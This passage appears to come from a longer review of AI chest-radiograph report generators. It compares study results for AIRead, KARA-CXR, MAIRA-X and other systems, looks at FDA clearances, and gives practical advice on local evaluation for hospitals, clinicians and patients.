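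Two of the paper's five authors have a financial interest in the result. Saehoon Kim is chief technical officer of Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead, and Hyungjin Kim is its medical director. Both own shares in the company, according to the conflict-of-interest statement by Lim and colleagues. According to the same statement, Woo Hyeon Lim has no ties to the company and controlled the data and the analysis. But Lim was also one of the three raters, and all three work in the same hospital department as Hyungjin Kim.

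Blinding gives some protection against bias. Raters could easily recognise MedGemma's 275-word reports, but AIRead's reports overlapped with the radiologists' in length, so raters would have found it hard to consistently favour one over the other. The raters hardly agreed on which of AIRead's reports contained an unacceptable miss (kappa 0.07). Such misses were rare, which tends to lower kappa, but the exact figure of 5.3% still deserves little weight.

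### KARA-CXR in four settings

Another Soombit.ai model, KARA-CXR, did not beat the radiologists. Eui Jin Hwang of Seoul National University Hospital led the study, published in *Radiology* in September 2025. It covered 1,539 people from an intensive care unit, an emergency department, health check-ups and a public collection of outpatient films, according to ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026). Seven thoracic radiologists judged the reports. The comparison with radiologists excluded the intensive care patients.

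| | KARA-CXR | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable with minor edits at most | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Acceptable unchanged | 66.8% | 75.7% |
| Sensitivity for abnormalities that need follow-up | 81.2% | 59.4% |
| Specificity | 81.0% | 93.6% |

The first row shows no significant difference, but radiologists' reports were clearly more likely to be usable without changes. KARA-CXR again found more abnormalities and raised more false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* adds that most of the radiologists surveyed did not consider the AI reports reliable enough to replace their own. In an editorial, Chen Jiang Wu and Joon Beom Seo ranked models at this level between residents and board-certified radiologists.

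KARA-CXR scored 88.4% and AIRead scored 84.5% in the other study, but this doesn't mean that KARA-CXR is better. The radiologists' own reports also scored much higher in the KARA-CXR study, 89.2% against 74.3%, probably because people who come for a check-up have more normal films than emergency patients.

These results are less independent than they look. Lim and colleagues state that the model in Hong's 2025 study was an early version of AIRead, and KARA-CXR has the same training figures as that model, 8.8 million reports from 42 institutions. Much of the best evidence that specialised generators can match radiologists therefore comes from one family of models, and a hospital can't assume this evidence applies to another company's product.

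### MAIRA-X and the reporting of lines and tubes

MAIRA-X provides some evidence from outside that family. Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, built it from MAIRA-2 and trained it on 3.1 million Mayo studies, with special attention to nine types of line and tube. In *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists reviewed 600 studies without knowing whether a radiologist or the model had written each report. Half the studies reflected the clinic's usual mix, and the other half included extra cases with rare devices and unusual positions. Three radiologists checked each report.

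| | Original reports | MAIRA-X |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences without an error | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Reports that needed no changes | 84.5% | 79.4% |
| Reports with at least one omission | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| Reports with a critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |

Doctors use whole reports, so the nearly equal figures for sentences understate the difference between the two. If 97.4% of sentences are right, only about 79% of nine-sentence reports will be right throughout. The difference in critical error rates was statistically significant, although Sharma and colleagues call the rates comparable.

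Reviewers often disagreed about what counted as an error. For 82% of the sentences corrected or added, only one of the three reviewers made the change. The three most senior radiologists therefore re-examined every report with a suspected critical error and decided each case by majority. By their count, 1.2% of the original reports and 3.1% of MAIRA-X's contained a critical error. Both rates fell from the first review, but MAIRA-X's went from one and a half times the radiologists' rate to two and a half times.

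MAIRA-X described the type and number of devices much better than MAIRA-2, but it still scored poorly on reporting incorrect positions. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which only 8.4% of devices were misplaced. In one published case, MAIRA-X reported that the tip of a new central catheter was in the large vein above the heart, the correct position. Two reviewers considered the catheter misplaced, though they disagreed about where the tip was, and the third made no changes.

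MAIRA-2, which was trained on several public collections, scored at least 10 percentage points lower than MAIRA-X on several measures when both read Mayo films. MAIRA-X could lose some of this advantage at a hospital whose films it was not trained on.

### Junior radiologists with Janus-Pro-CXR

A draft's value also depends on what a radiologist does with it. *From Bench to Bedside* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the DeepSeek paper discussed above, tested this with junior radiologists in several Chinese hospitals. For each patient, one junior radiologist edited a draft from Janus-Pro-CXR while another wrote a report without help. A senior radiologist then revised the reports before the hospital issued one.

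The radiologists with drafts averaged 119 seconds per report, compared with 147 for those without. Their reports scored 4.37 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.11. At least three of five experts preferred the assisted report in 52.7% of cases. The system has only 1 billion parameters and takes one or two seconds per film on a laptop with a graphics card, so a small hospital could run it.

In the study by Bai and colleagues, radiologists with drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 55.2% of cases and those without in 36.4%, a difference that needs more scrutiny than the paper gave it. They suggest that the drafts gave junior radiologists the confidence to turn "possible bilateral bronchitis" into "bilateral bronchitis". A firmer diagnosis helps patients only if it is right. Without CT scans or another independent reference, the study cannot show whether the extra diagnoses were pneumonias that the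 unaided radiologists missed or false alarms that the radiologists with drafts accepted.

### Drafts in daily use at Northwestern

The largest test in routine care took place at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals around Chicago. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) followed radiologists who used AI-drafted reports for 11,980 radiographs between November 2023 and April 2024. About 82% were chest radiographs. The team's own model drafted each report within seconds from the radiograph, one earlier examination, the reason for the request and the name of the radiologist on duty, which allowed it to imitate that radiologist's style.

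The average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds, a saving of 29 seconds, with a margin of error from about 8 to 51 seconds. Huang and colleagues also report a total saving of 63 hours, which works out at 19 seconds per film. The two figures probably differ because the first comes from a statistical model that keeps the busiest radiologists from dominating the average. The radiologists edited the drafts, changing about 31 words for every 100 in a typical chest report.

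The quality checks found no harm, but they could easily have missed some. Radiologists added a formal correction to 16 of the 11,980 earlier reports and to 17 of those written with drafts. Such corrections cover only errors that somebody noticed later. The rate for the earlier reports, 0.13%, is about a ninth of the rate of critical errors that senior radiologists at Mayo confirmed in their colleagues' reports.

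Other radiologists also reviewed 200 chest reports that had started as drafts and 200 that had not, without knowing which were which, and found no difference in accuracy. But these samples were too small to reliably detect even a doubling of serious errors. If drafts raised the rate from 3% to 6%, about 6 reports in one group and 12 in the other would contain such errors, and chance alone often produces a gap of that size. The study was also not randomised, and it did not track how many of the drafts' errors remained in the signed reports.

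The team also tested using software to search the drafts for an unexpected pneumothorax that needed urgent attention. The software ran silently on 97,651 studies and raised 78 alerts, 56 of them for real pneumothoraces. It caught 24 of the 33 cases that met the team's criteria and had led a radiologist to call the patient's doctors. An alert was ready after a median of 24 seconds, while the radiologists' calls came after 24.5 minutes. An alert might have helped one patient with a large pneumothorax, who went home after a preliminary reading missed it and was called back by the hospital six hours later. Because the software missed nine of the 33 cases, a film without an alert still needs a prompt reading.

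### Errors that get past the radiologist

A smaller study, in which five radiologists read films with and without drafts, gives a better idea of how drafts change radiologists' decisions. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent* reports the ranges for the five readers.

| Detecting abnormalities | Without drafts | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.2–80.7% | 71.1–80.8% |
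| Specificity | 84.9–93.4% | 85.2–87.3% |

The drafts made the radiologists more alike. The least sensitive reader's sensitivity rose by at least 17 percentage points, while the most specific reader's specificity fell by at least 6, adding six or more false alarms for every 100 normal films. A department with many inexperienced readers may benefit, but its most careful readers could get worse.

The wider literature doesn't show how often this happens. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies of AI-written medical reports, 36 of them on chest films. They judged none at low risk of bias and 86 at high or serious risk. Only five were prospective or took place in real clinical work. They had planned to pool the results but couldn't, because no two studies measured the same outcome in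 a compatible way. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for acceptance, preference, safety and workload.

Time savings varied as well. In one study in the review, radiologists spent longer editing an AI-written impression than they did on their own (18.3 seconds versus 12.2). The review left out preprints, so it doesn't cover every recent system, but newer models would not fix the weak study designs. For instance, most studies did not properly account for failed or unusable reports, and leaving these out makes a system look better than it is.

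### Whether AI should report without a radiologist

Radiologists debated whether AI could report chest films at the 2025 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Warren Gefter of Penn Medicine argued that current systems are not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough. Saurabh Jha of the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania replied that doctors no longer use chest films to make diagnoses, so reporting them does not require a medical degree and AI could do it. In an informal poll, 68.4% of respondents sided with Gefter, according to RSNA.

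Jha's argument is strongest where the patient will get a CT scan regardless of what the film shows. Elsewhere, doctors often use the film to decide whether to order a scan, so a missed nodule may go undetected for months. The argument also depends on which system reads the film, since rates of unacceptable misses ranged from 5.3% to 43.0% across the five models in the Seoul study.

Hong, commenting on the debate, argues that a system can work autonomously only if its reports contain no unsupported statements. AIRead's 0.3% rate suggests that developers can solve most of this problem. Hong's other objections are harder to resolve by improving the model. Systems still struggle with rare and subtle findings, and no legal framework establishes who is responsible when an unsupervised system misses one.

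Some studies define successful autonomous reporting too loosely. *CXR-LLaVA* includes reports that need minor revision, although nobody revises an autonomous report. By that definition, the model's success rate was 72.7%, against 84.0% for the original reports. Only 51.3% of the model's reports were acceptable unchanged, close to the originals' 54.0%, while 22% were unacceptable, compared with 12% of the originals. The films came from the Indiana collection, in which most are normal, and this probably raised the model's score.

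### What the US regulator has cleared

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared software that points out abnormalities on chest films. A recent example is DeepHealth's Chest XRay, cleared in September 2026. It detects suspected abnormalities and marks where they are, according to *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026). *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes it as reportedly one of the first cleared chest products built on a foundation model, a large model that developers train broadly and then adapt. This type of clearance, known as 510(k), means the FDA considers a product substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It covers only the stated use, so software cleared to mark nodules is not cleared to write reports.

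Two companies that want to sell report-drafting software have reached an earlier stage, the FDA's breakthrough designation. This gives a company closer contact with the FDA and faster review, but it does not permit sales and is not a finding that the product works. Aidoc received the designation for First Read, which drafts preliminary reports from chest films (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). First Read covers more than 100 findings, according to Reuter (*Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, 2026). Harrison.ai announced in November that its own drafting software had received the same designation (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

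AIRead, which did best in the Seoul study, is for research use only. In its 2023 document on GPT-4V, OpenAI said the model was unfit for any medical function. A chatbot may describe a radiograph even if no regulator has assessed it for that purpose.

### A hospital with radiologists

The evidence a hospital needs depends on how it plans to use the system. If the system will draft reports, the hospital needs to know how accurate the signed reports are and how long they take, including corrections. If it will serve as a second reader, the hospital needs to know how many findings it catches that the radiologists missed, and how many false alarms they must dismiss for each one. If it will send urgent alerts, the hospital also needs to know how fast it is and what happens to the films without an alert.

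A local test could begin by running the system silently on several weeks of consecutive films, as Northwestern did. Including every film keeps the portable, rotated and crowded ones that many published studies exclude. The system should receive the same inputs it will receive in later use. Radiologists who had no part in choosing the product can then rate its drafts and the original reports without knowing which is which.

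Rare findings need a separate test set. If 5% of films show a pneumothorax, 1,200 consecutive films will contain about 60. Even if the system finds all 60, its true miss rate for pneumothoraces could be as high as 5%. Misplaced tubes are rarer, so the hospital would have to search its archive for them. Films for the image-swap test would come from the same archive.

Once radiologists start using the drafts, the hospital can save each draft alongside the signed report and have another radiologist read a sample of the films from scratch. For each error in a draft, the reviewer records whether the signed report corrected it. This directly measures how often radiologists correct errors in the drafts, which the Northwestern study could not do. Comparing overall error rates with and without drafts takes many more films. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3.0% to 4.6%, the difference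 in the MAIRA-X study, a hospital would need about 2,200 reports with drafts and 2,200 without. Any update to the model is a reason to repeat at least part of the test.

### A clinician without a radiologist

A doctor in a small clinic may have to act on a film hours or days before a radiologist sees it. The fair comparison for an AI system there is with that doctor reading the film alone, but few studies make it. The closest is an earlier Northwestern study, *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department* (Huang, Neill and colleagues, 2023), in which emergency physicians rated reports on 500 films and found the AI's reports about as accurate as the radiologists'. This is encouraging, but the raters were the kind of doctor the system would advise, and they may miss the same faint signs that it does.

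The figures for KARA-CXR give an idea of what such a doctor could expect from a good specialised system. The table applies them to 1,000 hypothetical patients, 200 of whom have an abnormality that needs follow-up.

| Per 1,000 patients | KARA-CXR | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormalities found | 162 | 119 |
| Abnormalities missed | 38 | 81 |
| False alarms | 152 | 51 |
| Share of negative reports that are wrong | 6% | 10% |

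The system would miss fewer abnormalities but would send 100 more healthy people for further tests. That trade-off could be worthwhile if a CT scanner is down the corridor, but much less so if the nearest one is a day's travel away. About one in 18 negative reports would still be wrong, so a doctor who suspects serious disease should not rule it out because of one.

To test a system locally, the clinic could collect old films for which it later received a radiologist's report or a CT result, perhaps 100 with the finding it worries about most and 100 without. The doctors would write down their own reading before seeing the system's, then note each time they changed their minds and whether the change was correct. If the system leads them to correct more errors than it introduces, it is probably useful there. A cleared detection product is a safer starting point than a chatbot, because its maker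 has to state which findings it covers. The tests of single findings showed that general-purpose models may miss nearly every case of one condition while reporting another on most films.

### A patient with a chatbot

The reader studies and trials described here tested radiologists, doctors and software, not patients acting alone on a chatbot's answer. Patients are in a harder position because they may upload a screenshot or a photograph of a screen, in which a faint line can disappear, and they can't tell a correct description from a fluent but wrong one. To support this use, a study would have to track what patients did next, especially how many delayed care after being wrongly told their radiograph was normal.

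Patients can't meaningfully test a chatbot's accuracy themselves. Someone with a radiologist's report could check whether the chatbot finds the same things, but a system that is right half the time would often give a correct answer on a single film. Getting the same answer twice doesn't confirm that it's correct either, since some models repeat their mistakes.

A more reasonable use is to give the chatbot the radiologist's written report and ask it to explain the terms. It then works from the radiologist's reading of the film, although it can still explain a term wrongly or make a minor finding sound alarming. If there is no report yet, a chatbot's reading can suggest questions for the doctor. Breathlessness, chest pain or coughing up blood needs medical attention regardless of the chatbot's reading.
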